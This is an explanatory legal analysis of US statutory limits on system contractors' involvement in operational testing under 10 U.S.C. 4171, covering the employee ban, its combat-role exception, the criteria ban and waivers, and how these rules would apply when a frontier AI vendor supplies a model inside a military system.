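# Statutory limits on system contractors' involvement in US operational testing, and their application to frontier AI models

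## What operational testing is and who takes part in it

Suppose an Army brigade is to test an AI model that helps its staff plan operations. The soldiers use laptops to reach the model over a network, but it runs on servers that its developer controls. The developer's engineers maintain those servers, fix faults and install new versions. US law restricts what a developer may do in tests of this kind. In the main test of a major weapon program, the developer's employees may do only the work that the Pentagon plans to give them in combat, and the developer may not help set the test's criteria. The question is how much the developer may do in the brigade's test, and whether the brigade can hold the test without it.

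Both restrictions are in section 4171 of title 10 of the United States Code, the title that governs the armed forces. They are part of a testing system that developed around aircraft, ships and vehicles. The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, as in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of its testing office, DOT&E, but the statutes use the older name.

### Developmental and operational tests

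In developmental testing of a new transport helicopter, for example, the manufacturer's engineers and test pilots fly prototypes fitted with instruments that measure lift and vibration. If a gearbox overheats, they redesign it and fly again. Government engineers work alongside them or run their own trials. The manufacturer has to take part because the purpose of this testing is to finish the design.

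In operational testing, an ordinary aviation unit operates the helicopter. Its own pilots fly troops at night, in dust and under mock attack, and its own mechanics make repairs with the manuals and spare parts they would have in war. A helicopter that met every engineering specification can still fail if, for example, the unit's mechanics need two days for a repair that the manufacturer's specialists used to finish in an afternoon. Testers would miss this problem if those specialists helped with the repair.

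GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, draws the line in the same place: contractors and the government both conduct developmental tests, while the government conducts operational tests. (Live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does, has a statute of its own.)

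Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines an operational test as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", of a weapon, a piece of equipment, a munition, or a "key component" of one. The test's purpose must be to determine whether the item is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users", and the definition also covers the evaluation of the results. The words "key component" matter for AI because a model will often be one part of a larger planning or targeting system. The reference to typical users also matters because, on a plain reading, it excludes a demonstration in which the developer's best prompt writers operate the model.

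Neither section 139 nor section 4171 defines "effective" or "suitable", so the definitions come from Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole department, defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in contested conditions. Suitability is the degree to which the unit can keep the system working in the field, which includes reliability, maintenance, training, logistics, safety and documentation. Both measures concern the unit using the system. If the brigade's model drafts excellent plans but jamming cuts the link to the servers for half the day, the testers would have to count that against it.

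The instruction sorts operational tests into five types:

- An early operational assessment takes place while the technology is still maturing, and may rest on documents, simulations and early test data.
- An operational assessment can use a system that has not yet reached its production form.
- The initial operational test uses the production version, or articles representative of it, with trained operators in dedicated field tests.
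- Follow-on tests come later, when the system, its mission or the threat changes. The policy calls for a more dynamic programme of them where a system will itself change quickly, and gives AI-enabled systems as an example.
- Operational demonstrations serve programs on a faster purchasing route for rapid prototyping and fielding.

Section 4171 turns on the initial operational test.

### Simulations and paperwork

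Congress has ruled out some substitutes for that test. Under section 4171(h) of the U.S. Code, an operational assessment does not count towards the production rule in 4171(a) if it is based exclusively on computer modeling, simulation, or an analysis of requirements, engineering proposals, design specifications or other program documents. Testers may still use a simulation alongside field trials, for example to represent a missile salvo that nobody could safely stage. The department's instruction allows this once they have checked and accredited the simulation.

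The word "model" has two meanings here. In the instruction, modeling and simulation refer to a representation that stands in for a real system, such as a computer copy of a missile in flight. The brigade's AI model is the real system, or part of it, so putting ten thousand test questions to it in a laboratory is probably not "computer modeling" in the sense of 4171(h). The exercise still does not meet the definition in section 139, because it has no typical military users and no realistic combat conditions. The exclusion in 4171(h) would more naturally apply to an assessment based only on the technical documentation in the program's files, or to one in which software simulates both the staff officers and the enemy.

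A harder case is a staff exercise, a common form of training for headquarters, in which real officers use the real model to fight a computer-simulated enemy. Because the users and the system under test are real, the better reading is that an assessment of the exercise would not rest exclusively on simulation. Someone would still have to judge whether the conditions were realistic enough, and for a major program that would first be the official who approves the test plan.

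### The production decision

The armed services usually begin buying a system with low-rate initial production, a limited first run that lets the manufacturer prove its production methods and supplies articles for testing. According to GAO, initial operational tests have traditionally used articles from this run. These articles need to be close to what the troops will receive. For hardware, the Department of Defense asks for articles assembled with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes intended for full production, along with working drafts of the maintenance manuals. For software, a representative system consists of the hardware and software intended for deployment, with representative networks and cyber defences around it.

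Full-rate production comes next and supplies most of the order. A major weapon program may not begin it until the initial operational test is complete. The final decision to proceed must also wait until the test director, the Pentagon official who oversees operational testing, has submitted a report to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defense committees have received it. In the report, the director must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat.

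The text of section 4171 does not require a favorable finding. The Pentagon may put a system into full production even if the director has found it deficient, but Congress will have the finding first. Because the law secures information for Congress, the credibility of the test matters more than a simple pass mark would suggest. If the department decides to use a system in operations before the full-rate decision, the director must report as soon as practicable after that earlier decision.

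Low-rate production is a poor fit for software, which has no assembly line. The 2024 instruction ties a software program's initial operational test to the decision to field it. In December 2025, Congress left the wording of section 4171 unchanged but exempted new software programs from that test in a separate provision. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the provision beside the section. Because of this exemption, which AI purchases still require the test has to be considered separately.

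### The test director, the agencies, the program office and the contractor

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the test director) is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Congress created the office, known as DOT&E, in September 1983. Section 139 makes the director independent of every Pentagon official responsible for acquisition. The director can take views straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's clearance, send observers to any operational test and see any department record that the work requires. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. For operational testing, the director approves the test plans for major programs, monitors the testing, analyses the results and reports on them, but does not run the tests.

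The office has shrunk since May 2025, when the Secretary of Defense ordered it to drop functions that no statute required and to cut its civilian staff. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions that May, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Amy Henninger became director in March 2026, according to DOT&E. In August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending public versions of the office's findings. Section 4171 requires reports to the Secretary, two under secretaries and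 the congressional committees, but does not require publication.

The operational test agencies plan and run the tests. The Army has its Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy has its Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Air Force has an operational test center. Each agency reports directly to the head of its service, so it doesn't answer to the people who are buying the system. Its staff write the detailed plan, control the schedule, check the data and evaluate the results. The test director's staff then analyse the same data separately. In the opening example, the Army's command would run the test, and the brigade's officers would supply the typical users.

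The program office is the buyer. Its program manager answers for cost, schedule and performance, and so has an interest in a good result and an early one. The office pays for the test out of the program's funds. It also has to make sure that the system is ready and that the testers have what they need, and much of that depends on the purchase contract. The Department of Defense wants a team of testers, users and specialists to work out in advance what access the contract should give them to the contractor's data, tools, test articles and expertise. For AI-enabled systems, the same team advises the program manager on access to algorithms, data and models. If the contract leaves this access out, the program office may later be able to use a model but not examine it.

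The system contractor is the company that develops or produces the system. It normally takes part in developmental testing and delivers the articles that the unit will try out. The instruction tells operational testers to use contractor and developmental tests as much as they can, after a formal process for deciding which data are good enough, and to use the initial operational test for questions those earlier tests did not settle. Some of the data in the final evaluation may therefore come from a contractor whose employees took no part in the field test.

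### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer, the vendor, may sell it to the Pentagon directly or through another contractor. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough of the right computer chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, but many vendors of leading models keep them secret because anyone who copied them would have most of what the vendor spent its money on.

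Hosting a model means running its weights on servers and answering requests. The vendor can do this in its own data centres or on machines rented from a cloud company, and a customer can do it too if the vendor hands over a copy. Users reach a hosted model through an interface, which lets software on a laptop send text or images to the server and get an answer back. They see only what they send and receive, not the weights, the other software around the model, or any changes to either.

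Safeguards are part of what the vendor controls. Vendors train models to refuse certain requests and often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. A request to plan an attack may trigger a safeguard meant for the general public, and a vendor may loosen that safeguard for a military customer. An officer who gets a poor answer, or none, cannot always tell whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard interfered.

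Another difficulty is that the model in use may differ from the one tested. Vendors often release new models, and they can also adjust the safeguards or standing instructions of a model already in service. A unit would notice if someone worked on its helicopter in the hangar, but it might not notice a change to a model in a distant data centre.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. The same weights can give weak or strong results depending on the wording of the prompts, the tools the model can use (such as a search engine or a map database), any further training, and whether safeguards are on. A test with poorly written prompts can understate what the model would do for a skilled user, while a test that the vendor's specialists have tuned may overstate what a tired staff officer will get out of it.

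### Section 4171 in outline

The provisions that matter most for the brigade and the vendor are these:

- Under subsection (a), a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational test.
- Under subsection (b), the test director must approve the plans for a major program's operational testing in writing before it starts, and must report on the results before the final decision to go beyond low-rate production.
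- Subsection (d) contains the employee ban, which keeps the system contractor's employees out of the conduct of the initial operational test except to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to operate, maintain and support the system in combat.
- Subsection (e) limits whom the test director may hire for advice on a test, and its third paragraph is the criteria ban, which keeps the system's developers out of setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment and evaluation.

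## The ban on contractor employees and its combat-role exception

Section 4171(d) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars any "person employed by the contractor for the system being tested" from being "involved in the conduct" of a major weapon program's initial operational test. Its second sentence, the combat-role exception, lifts the ban "to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans" for the contractor's employees to take part in the system's "operation, maintenance, and support" when it is "deployed in combat".

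Suppose an Army battalion is testing a new air-defence radar, and on the fourth day the transmitter fails. Two of the manufacturer's employees could repair it. One is a factory technician who has flown in for the test. The other is a field representative who works beside the battalion's mechanics all year and who, under the Army's plans, would deploy with them in a war. The ban stops the technician from making the repair, but the exception allows the field representative to do it. The exact wording matters most in cases that fall between these two, such as a technician who would spend a war at the factory repairing circuit boards that the battalion had sent back.

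### How Congress wrote the rule

Congress enacted the ban in October 1986, in a new section 2366 of title 10 covering both live-fire and operational testing. The National Academies' *The Live Fire Test Legislation* reprints the original text, in which the ban was a single sentence with no exception. Under that version, even the field representative would have been barred from operational testing. The ban took effect immediately, applying to any decision after 18 October 1986 to go beyond low-rate production, whereas the live-fire requirements applied only to decisions after May 1987.

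Congress added the exception in December 1987 through section 802(b) of Public Law 100-180, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. The notes give no reason for it. In November 1989, section 802 of Public Law 101-189 moved the ban and the exception into a new section 2399 on operational testing and put the limits on advisers and test criteria next to them. Section 2399 became section 4171 in January 2022. Congress has made many changes to the rest of the section since 1989, but none to the ban or the exception.

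Congress had an absolute ban for a little over a year, then decided that it went too far and added the exception. That history is a reason to give the exception practical effect but also to keep it within its terms, because Congress could have repealed the ban and chose to qualify it instead.

The 1986 section let the President suspend any of its provisions in time of war or mobilisation. When Congress moved the employee ban in 1989, that power stayed with the live-fire rules, now section 4172, and section 4171 has no equivalent. Nor can anyone waive the employee ban in peacetime. The test director may waive the separate limit on hiring advisers, with a written finding and a review by the Pentagon's inspector general, but subsection (d) has no waiver procedure. The Pentagon can therefore include contractor employees in the test only if it plans for them to have a role in combat.

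Congress also expected the test director to answer for conflicts of interest. In a 1990 report on the director's use of contractors, GAO cited the conference report on the 1989 act as holding the director ultimately responsible for the consequences of any contractor participation in operational testing. The director had this responsibility even though other defence agencies awarded the director's contracts.

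### The F/A-18 test

Before the ban, the Navy relied on the contractor for maintenance and logistics when it tested its F/A-18 fighter. GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986), published two months after the ban became law, found that the contractor's equipment, procedures, transport, parts stocks and response systems did not fully represent what the fleet would have. The Navy's testers therefore could not fully evaluate how often the aircraft would be available to fly, and they could report only trends on logistics.

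More than two years after three Marine squadrons received the aircraft, Navy and Marine units still depended heavily on contractors to maintain it. Field officials told GAO that the services lacked their own repair capacity, mainly because automatic equipment for diagnosing faulty electronics had arrived late. To limit the damage to readiness, contractors ran electronics repair shops at the Lemoore, California, and Cecil Field, Florida, naval air stations. The units also used more spare parts than they should have needed.

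The Pentagon agreed that the missing maintenance support had limited the evaluation. It said that it could not afford to set up a complete maintenance organisation just for a test, and that the readiness of the F/A-18 squadrons exceeded its goals.

The reply has some merit. A new aircraft reaches the testers before the Navy has trained all its mechanics or bought all their equipment, and if only the contractor can fix the aircraft, a strict ban may delay the test. GAO's account is good evidence that contractor support can hide what a test should measure, but weaker evidence that the support caused the later trouble, which came from the late equipment. The testers had expected that trouble, since their report recommended getting the equipment sooner, but they could not find out how well a squadron would cope without the contractor.

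The audit does not show how common such cases were. GAO reviewed more than 60 reports since 1970 and counted 32 cases in which a test had failed to reproduce operating conditions. But that count also included tests with unrepresentative sites, weather or enemy equipment, and GAO did not separately count the tests in which contractor personnel were the problem.

### Why the exception belongs with the ban

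The heading of subsection (d) refers to the impartiality of contractor testing personnel, but impartiality is only part of the concern. Three premises explain the whole rule: the contractor gains from a good result, its experts can make a system perform better than troops would, and the test is supposed to predict how the system will perform in combat.

According to GAO's summary of Senate hearings in June 1983, contractors and their staff wanted production to go ahead because their profits and jobs depended on it. Pentagon officials also had reputations at stake. An employee's interest in the outcome can bias a test even without cheating. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a radar shut down because of a fault or because an operator pressed the wrong key, and honest people often settle such doubts in their own favour.

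Contractor employees' expertise would distort the test even if they were all impartial. Suppose the radar runs for an average of 100 hours before it fails. If the factory technician needs 5 hours to repair it, the radar works for 100 of every 105 hours, or about 95% of the time. If the battalion's own mechanics need 25 hours, it works for 100 of every 125, or 80%. Testers would measure 95% if the technician made the repairs, but a battalion that went to war without the technician would get 80%.

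These two premises support a total ban like the one of 1986, but the need to predict combat performance supports only a partial ban. Suppose the field representative will deploy with the battalion and repairs take 10 hours with their help. The radar will then work about 91% of the time in combat. A test that excluded the representative would give Congress a figure of 80%, which is 11 points too low. The exception follows because an accurate test has to include any contractor staff who will be present in combat, doing only what they will do there.

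The exception doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the field representative still works for a company that wants the contract for full production. Congress accepted that risk for work the representative would do in combat anyway. It had no reason to accept the risk for scoring the radar's performance in a test, since that isn't a combat task.

The exception relies on a plan that may not hold. Contractor staff may refuse to enter a war zone, or the Pentagon may let their contract lapse, and then the 91% would be as wrong as the 95% was. The statute does not address this possibility. Testers can reduce the risk by running part of the test without the field representative, which would show how much the unit depends on that person. Subsection (d) allows this because it permits contractor staff to take part but does not require it.

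### Reading the words

The ban applies to a "person employed by the contractor", so it doesn't cover software such as the radar's built-in diagnostics, even if the manufacturer wrote it. A technician on the manufacturer's payroll is plainly covered. It is less clear whether the ban covers a self-employed specialist whom the manufacturer hires for the week or an engineer on loan from a sister company. Both may take part if "employed" requires an employment contract with the manufacturer, but not if it means anyone whose services the manufacturer is using. The wider meaning suits the ban's purpose better, because otherwise a company could escape the ban by changing the paperwork. Even the wider meaning would not cover a retired engineer who still owns shares in the company and volunteers to help, although that person has much the same interest in the result.

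A factory technician who replaces a transmitter during a test is "involved in the conduct" of the test, as is anyone else whose work can change what the testers measure. The exception supports this reading. It lifts the ban for operation, maintenance and support, and Congress would not have needed to lift the ban for maintenance if maintenance had never counted as involvement. It is therefore hard to argue that the phrase covers only the people who run the test by giving the orders, operating the radar and recording the data.

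The phrase also covers work outside the field test, because section 4171 takes its definition of operational testing from section 139, and that definition includes the evaluation of results. On a natural reading, an employee who helped the testers decide a month later which failures to count would be involved in the conduct of the test and evaluation.

But the phrase must have a limit. The criteria ban prohibits contractors from being involved "(in any way)" in setting a test's criteria, and subsection (d) lacks those words. An employee who trains the battalion's operators before the test begins, or who watches from a hillside without speaking to anyone, is probably not involved in its conduct. A telephone helpline is a harder case. If an operator calls the manufacturer during a mock air raid and gets the radar working again on its advice, the call has affected the result just as a visit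 would have, so it should count as involvement and be lawful only under the exception.

The words "to the extent" make the exception proportional. A contractor's employees may take part in the test only as far as their planned combat role goes, so having some role in combat does not exempt all of a company's staff from the ban. If the Army plans to send one field representative with each battalion, the manufacturer may not send four to the test. If the representative would reach a broken radar within a day in combat, arriving in ten minutes during the test goes beyond the plan.

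How finely to measure the extent of contractor involvement is open to argument. A lenient reader would allow any contractor maintenance in the test as long as the plan includes some, while a strict reader would compare tasks, numbers, tools and response times. The strict comparison has the stronger case, because "extent" is a word of degree and the repair figures above show why degree matters. But the exception refers to "persons employed by that contractor" and not to particular individuals, so even under the strict comparison the manufacturer could fill the single post with its best engineer. A test plan could address this by specifying the representative's grade and experience. That would apply GAO's recommendation, made about realism in general, that test personnel should match the qualifications of those who will do the job in the field.

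The word "plans" refers to the Secretary of Defense's plans, which presumably include the support plans that the services make on the Secretary's behalf. A contractor's hope of having a role in combat does not count. Congress did not say that the plan must be in writing, although elsewhere in section 4171 it required the test director's test-plan approvals and waivers to be in writing. A cautious reader would still want a document that predates the test. Without one, a program office could wait until the transmitter failed and then claim that the factory technician had a planned role in combat.

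On the F/A-18, the contractor was doing a kind of repair work that the military's own bases normally do. GAO's account does not suggest that the Navy had planned to use contractors for this work in combat, so the present exception would probably not have covered them. Contractors nevertheless went on doing it for years. The exception depends on what the Pentagon plans at the time of the test, so an accurate forecast of what will happen is not enough unless the Pentagon has adopted it as a plan.

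An office whose mechanics are not ready may therefore be tempted to rewrite its support plan to include the contractor, so that it can hold its test on time. If the Pentagon intends to follow the new plan, the test measures a force that really will depend on civilians, and the report to Congress can mention that dependence. If the plan exists only on paper, the test measures a force that will never exist. Subsection (d) offers no help in distinguishing the two cases, but a funded contract for wartime support, with named posts and arrangements to transport and protect the people in them, would be good evidence of a real plan. A plan to use contractors for the first two years and soldiers afterwards is a harder case. The exception would cover the contractors, because combat could come in those two years, but the test would show little about how the system would perform once soldiers took over.

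Read literally, the "and" in "operation, maintenance, and support" might require a contractor's employees to do all three jobs in combat before the exception applied to them. Soldiers normally operate the radar themselves, so the field representative would fail that requirement, and the exception would hardly ever apply. It makes more sense to read the phrase as a list of kinds of work, and to read "to the extent" as limiting the exception to the kinds that the plan assigns to the contractor's employees.

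"Support" is the loosest of the three terms. It covers spare parts, manuals and a helpline, but it could also be read to cover a specialist who advises the operator on which blips are aircraft. That wider reading does little harm if the plan provides such a specialist for every operator in combat. Otherwise, operators in the test get help that the troops will not have. Under either reading, the list leaves out recording data and judging failures, so the field representative may repair the transmitter, but a government tester should record how long the repair took and who was responsible for the failure.

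In the statute, "deployed in combat" describes the system, not the employee, so the exception can cover the technician who would spend a war at the factory. If the Army plans to ship the radar's broken circuit boards back there in wartime, the technician helps maintain the radar while it is in combat and may do the same in the test, provided that the boards spend as long in transit as they would in a war. The technician may not fly out to the battalion. The words do not require the employee to share the danger, though one could argue that Congress had such people in mind, and in 1987 that may have been the usual picture. The same point will matter for a vendor's staff who run servers far from the fighting.

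The exception still requires a planned role in combat. If the field representative would help with the radar in peacetime but leave when war came, they have no such role and must stay out of the initial operational test.

Section 4171 sets no penalty for breaking the ban. The test director enforces the ban and can refuse to approve a plan that gives contractor employees too large a role. If they take part anyway, the director can report to Congress that the test was not adequate.

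### What Pentagon and Air Force policy add

The Pentagon's own rule is broader than the statute in both its ban and its exception. Paragraph 3.3.c of the December 2024 Department of Defense instruction allows the contractor's employees to participate in operational testing only to the extent of their planned role once the system is "deployed in real DoD missions and operations". This rule applies to operational testing in general, not just to the initial operational test of major weapon programs that the statute covers. It also accepts a planned role in any real mission, whereas the statute requires a role in combat.

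The wording is recent. The Pentagon's previous instruction, from November 2020, still had the phrase "deployed in combat" and applied to systems on the oversight list. The U.S. Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021) reprints that instruction and adds the Air Force's own rules in bold. A February 2025 notice at the front of the Air Force document says that the 2024 instruction has replaced all the Pentagon policy on operational testing that the document reprints.

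| Rule | Tests it covers | Role that lets an employee take part |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4171(d) | Initial operational tests of major weapon programs | Planned role in combat |
| Pentagon instruction, 2020 | Operational tests of systems on the oversight list | Planned role in combat |
| Pentagon instruction, 2024 | Operational tests in general | Planned role in real missions and operations |
| Air Force additions, 2021 | All Air Force and Space Force operational tests, whatever the purchasing route | As in the Pentagon instruction |

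The wording probably changed from "combat" to "real missions" because the 2024 instruction also governs business systems, such as software for pay or supplies, which never deploy in combat. The old phrase would have excluded the contractor staff who run these systems every day.

Both rules can apply to a major weapon program at once, because each limits contractor involvement. The field representative who would leave when war came has a planned role in real operations, which satisfies the instruction, but has no planned role in combat, which the statute requires. The representative therefore must stay out of the initial operational test but may take part in a follow-on test two years later, which only the instruction governs. The Pentagon can relax its instruction at any time, but it cannot use the instruction to relax the statute.

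The instruction also differs from the statute in smaller ways. It uses "other support" where the statute has "support", which fits the reading of the phrase as a list of kinds of help. It also requires only that the employees "are planned" to have the role, without naming the Secretary of Defense or anyone else as the planner. A support plan from the program office might therefore be enough for a test outside the statute.

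Air Force policy applies the contractor limits to every operational test, but it lets contractor staff observe one if the program office justifies their presence, the test organisation approves, and they do not influence the event. It also identifies logistics, training, failure analysis, test data, and special software or instruments as areas where the system contractor can be useful. The test plan must explain how the testers will use this help and limit any bad effects.

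The rule on observers is consistent with the statute, since someone who only watches is not involved in the conduct of the test. Whether the manufacturer may help analyse failures depends on what it does. If the transmitter burns out and only the manufacturer can tell why, the testers can send the manufacturer the part and ask. The manufacturer then supplies information, and the testers decide what it means for the evaluation. If the manufacturer's engineers join the panel that classifies the failure, they are taking part in the evaluation, and explaining their role in the test plan does not create an exception that Congress left out. The Air Force's additions appear to remain in force, because the 2025 notice replaced only the Pentagon's text, but they now accompany a paragraph that no longer has any effect.

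### When one company builds the system and another supplies the model

Unlike the radar, which had one manufacturer, military AI often involves two companies: an integrator, which builds the planning or targeting system, and a vendor, whose model does part of the work inside it. For example, a June 2026 article in The Next Web reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, ran Anthropic's model Claude in early 2026. If a system like Maven had to pass an initial operational test with Claude inside it, and the Pentagon had a contract for the system with Palantir alone, the ban would apply to Palantir's employees, but it is less certain that it would apply to Anthropic's.

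The text favours leaving suppliers out of the ban. Subsection (d) refers to "the contractor for the system being tested", in the singular, and its exception refers to "that contractor". The next subsection, which limits advisers and the setting of criteria, by contrast covers companies that had worked on a system for a military department or "for another contractor of the Department of Defense". That wording fits a model vendor that supplies an integrator well. Congress evidently knew how to include suppliers but did not use similar wording in subsection (d).

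The ban's wording dates from 1986, and Congress wrote the broader language in 1989. Congress seems to have carried the older text over unrevised when it put the two together, so the difference between them may reflect their separate drafting more than a decision to exempt suppliers. But Congress enacted both subsections in the same act, and courts generally assume that such a difference is intentional.

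The purpose of the rule favours including the vendor. Suppose the system gives poor answers on the second day of the test. If a Palantir engineer rewrote the instructions the system sends to the model, the engineer would be involved in the conduct of the test, and the ban would apply unless the Pentagon planned for Palantir's engineers to do this in combat. An Anthropic engineer could make the same change with the same effect on the result. Anthropic would also have an interest in the outcome, since a poor result might lead Palantir to switch to a competitor's model. It would be odd for the law to forbid or allow the change depending on which company employed the engineer.

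Under some arrangements, the wording of the ban would cover the vendor without any appeal to the ban's purpose. The Pentagon might buy access to the model directly and provide it to the integrator, much as it supplies a standard engine to an aircraft builder. It would then have two contractors for parts of one system, and the singular "contractor" could reasonably mean each of them. Alternatively, the test might be of the model itself. Section 139 allows an operational test of a "key component", and the company that made the component being tested is the most obvious candidate for "the contractor for the system being tested". Whether the ban applies to the vendor could therefore depend on how the program office defines the boundary of the system.

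The 2024 instruction does not settle the matter, because it too refers to "the contractor for the system being developed". Read literally, the employee ban probably does not cover the staff of a vendor that only supplies an integrator. The test director can still decline to approve a plan that allows those staff unrestricted involvement. They also could not operate the system in the soldiers' place, because the operators have to be typical military users.

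A program office that wanted its result to withstand scrutiny would do better to treat both companies as contractors from the start. The vendor would lose little, because the exception would apply to its employees along with the ban, and they could still do any work in the test that the Pentagon planned for them to do in combat.

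## The ban on helping to set the test's criteria

Under the criteria ban, the last of three paragraphs in section 4171(e), a system's manufacturer may not help set the test's criteria. Suppose the radar's screen freezes for 40 seconds on the second day of the test and then recovers. Whether that counts as a failure depends on a rule the testers chose beforehand. If a freeze counts only when it lasts at least a minute, the radar had no failures that day. The manufacturer's field representative may repair the radar during the test, because the Army plans for that person to do so in combat, but neither the representative nor anyone else at the company may help choose the one-minute rule.

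### Who may advise the test director

Under paragraph (1) of the subsection in the U.S. Code, the test director may not hire anyone for "advisory and assistance services" on the testing of a system if they helped develop, produce or test it for a military department (such as the Army), a Defense Agency or another Pentagon contractor. The limit never expires, so a company that wrote part of a radar's software 20 years ago still may not advise the director on testing that radar, though a company that built a rival radar may. The limit applies only to the director, so the Army's test command may hire advisers whom the director could not.

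Paragraph (2) lets the director waive this limit after determining in writing that "sufficient steps" have secured the contractor's impartiality. Congress did not say which steps are sufficient, but the company might, for example, assign only staff who never worked on the radar. The Pentagon's Inspector General must review each waiver and assess it in a semi-annual report, but the director does not need the Inspector General's approval first.

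Both paragraphs may have little effect at present. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, the May 2025 memorandum that cut the director's staff also ended the office's authorisation to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise. While the memorandum stands, the director has no new advisers to whom a waiver could apply. The criteria ban is unaffected because it binds the system contractor regardless of who runs the test.

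### What the criteria ban covers

Paragraph (3)(A) applies to a contractor that has taken part, or is taking part, in developing, producing or testing a system for the same kinds of customer. That contractor may not be "involved (in any way)" in setting the criteria by which testers collect data, assess performance or evaluate the results. For the radar, the data collection criteria specify what the testers record, such as every position the radar reports. The performance criteria specify how close a reported position must be to the aircraft's true position. The evaluation criteria specify how many misses make the radar ineffective.

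The criteria ban has no exception for combat roles, which makes sense because nobody sets test criteria in combat. The director cannot waive the ban either, because the waiver power covers only "the limitation under paragraph (1)". If the director used a waiver to hire the radar's former software supplier, the supplier could advise on the schedule of trials but could not help choose the one-minute rule.

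The criteria ban applies to the contractor itself, while the employee ban applies to "persons employed" by it. A company can therefore break the criteria ban through a document or program it wrote, even if none of its staff attend a meeting.

The criteria ban also seems to cover more tests than subsection (d) does, including follow-on tests and tests of smaller systems. Subsection (d) is limited to major weapon programs and to the initial operational test. Paragraph (3)(A) states neither limit, and the definition of operational testing in U.S. Code section 139 covers any item of weapons, equipment or munitions. However, the paragraph refers to "the" operational test and evaluation, which could mean only the one that subsection (a) requires.

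Paragraph (3)(A) is too broad to take literally. Paragraph (1) concerns advisers who worked on "such system", meaning the one under test, but paragraph (3)(A) refers only to "a system". Its literal wording would stop a company that once built a truck for the Army from helping to set the criteria for testing a radar. Congress almost certainly meant the system under test.

The words "(in any way)" raise a practical problem. Testers may have to ask the manufacturer how precisely the radar records time, and the answer may shape their criteria. If answering made the manufacturer "involved", testers could hardly write criteria for a new system. It makes more sense to let the contractor supply facts about the system while the testers choose what to measure and what result is good enough. However, a manufacturer could still steer those choices by describing only the conditions in which the radar's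 clock works well.

### Companies that tested only for the government

The criteria ban Congress wrote in 1989 had no exceptions. If the Army had hired a laboratory to check how well the radar resisted jamming, the laboratory would have taken part in "testing" and so could not have helped set the criteria for the operational test, even if it had never worked for the manufacturer.

Congress added subparagraph (B) in October 1992 to exempt a contractor that had taken part "solely as a representative of" the federal government. In October 1994 it changed those words to "solely in testing for". The new wording made the laboratory's position safer, because it no longer had to show that it represented the government. It was worse for an engineering company that had helped the Army supervise the radar's design, because the company could have called itself the government's representative but had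 done more than test. The amendment notes do not explain either change. The other changes to this provision in the same section of the 1994 act only corrected cross-references, which suggests that Congress saw the new wording as a minor correction.

Subparagraph (B) lifts only the criteria ban. The laboratory may help the Army's test command set criteria, but the test director still needs a waiver to hire it as an adviser, because testing for a military department also counts under paragraph (1). This is an odd result, since setting criteria is the more sensitive job. For a system built for the Army, the rules combine as follows:

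| Company's part in the system | May the test director hire it as an adviser? | May it help set the criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Developed or produced it | Only with a waiver | No |
| Tested it for the developer | Only with a waiver | No |
| Tested it only for the Army | Only with a waiver | Yes |
| None | Yes | Yes |

### Waivers and the duty to report them

Section 4171(g) requires the director's annual report to describe each waiver granted since the previous report, and the Inspector General's assessment should appear in the semi-annual report. Examples of waivers, and Inspector General findings about them, are hard to find in public sources. That is only weak evidence that directors have granted none, because a mention might be a few lines in one of dozens of long reports. The website of DOT&E (2026) has listed annual reports back to 2000, although POGO found at one point that the menu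 of them had disappeared from the publications page.

It is also uncertain whether the director must still report waivers to Congress. A note after section 4171 refers to the termination of the reporting provisions in subsection (g). The termination comes from section 1061 of a December 2016 act (reprinted in the U.S. Code), which ends the duty to submit dozens of listed Pentagon reports to Congress after 31 December 2021. The list includes the director's annual report under section 139(h) and the waiver provision, under its old number, 2399(g). The act exempts a few reports from the cut-off, but not these two.

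The duty to produce the annual report itself is almost certainly still in force. On 27 December 2021, four days before the cut-off, Congress removed a January 2026 end date from section 139(h), a change that would have been pointless if the duty were about to lapse. In 2022 it tightened the rules for the unclassified version. In December 2025 it ordered the director to assess three more programs in "the annual report required by section 139(h)", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The latest report went to Congress on 13 March 2026 with a statement from DOT&E that it satisfies section 139.

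The duty to describe waivers is less secure, but the director probably must still describe them. Section 2399(g) prescribes part of the contents of the annual report rather than creating a separate report. The annual report also goes to the Secretary of Defense, and section 1061 ended only the duty to submit reports to Congress. Congress will see any description of a waiver because it receives the same report. One can argue that the duty ended, because Congress listed 2399(g) separately and never revived it, even though the December 2021 act took some other reports off the list.

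The Inspector General's duty has a firmer legal basis. Section 1061 does not list it, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 separately requires the semi-annual report. The office still issues these reports, and the DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2025) covers April to September 2025.

Section 4171 requires the director to report waivers but not to publish them. But POGO cites a separate statute that requires the Pentagon to post online the reports it must by law send to Congress. If the annual report must still describe waivers, the public should be able to read about them there.

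### Whether the ban covers a general-market model

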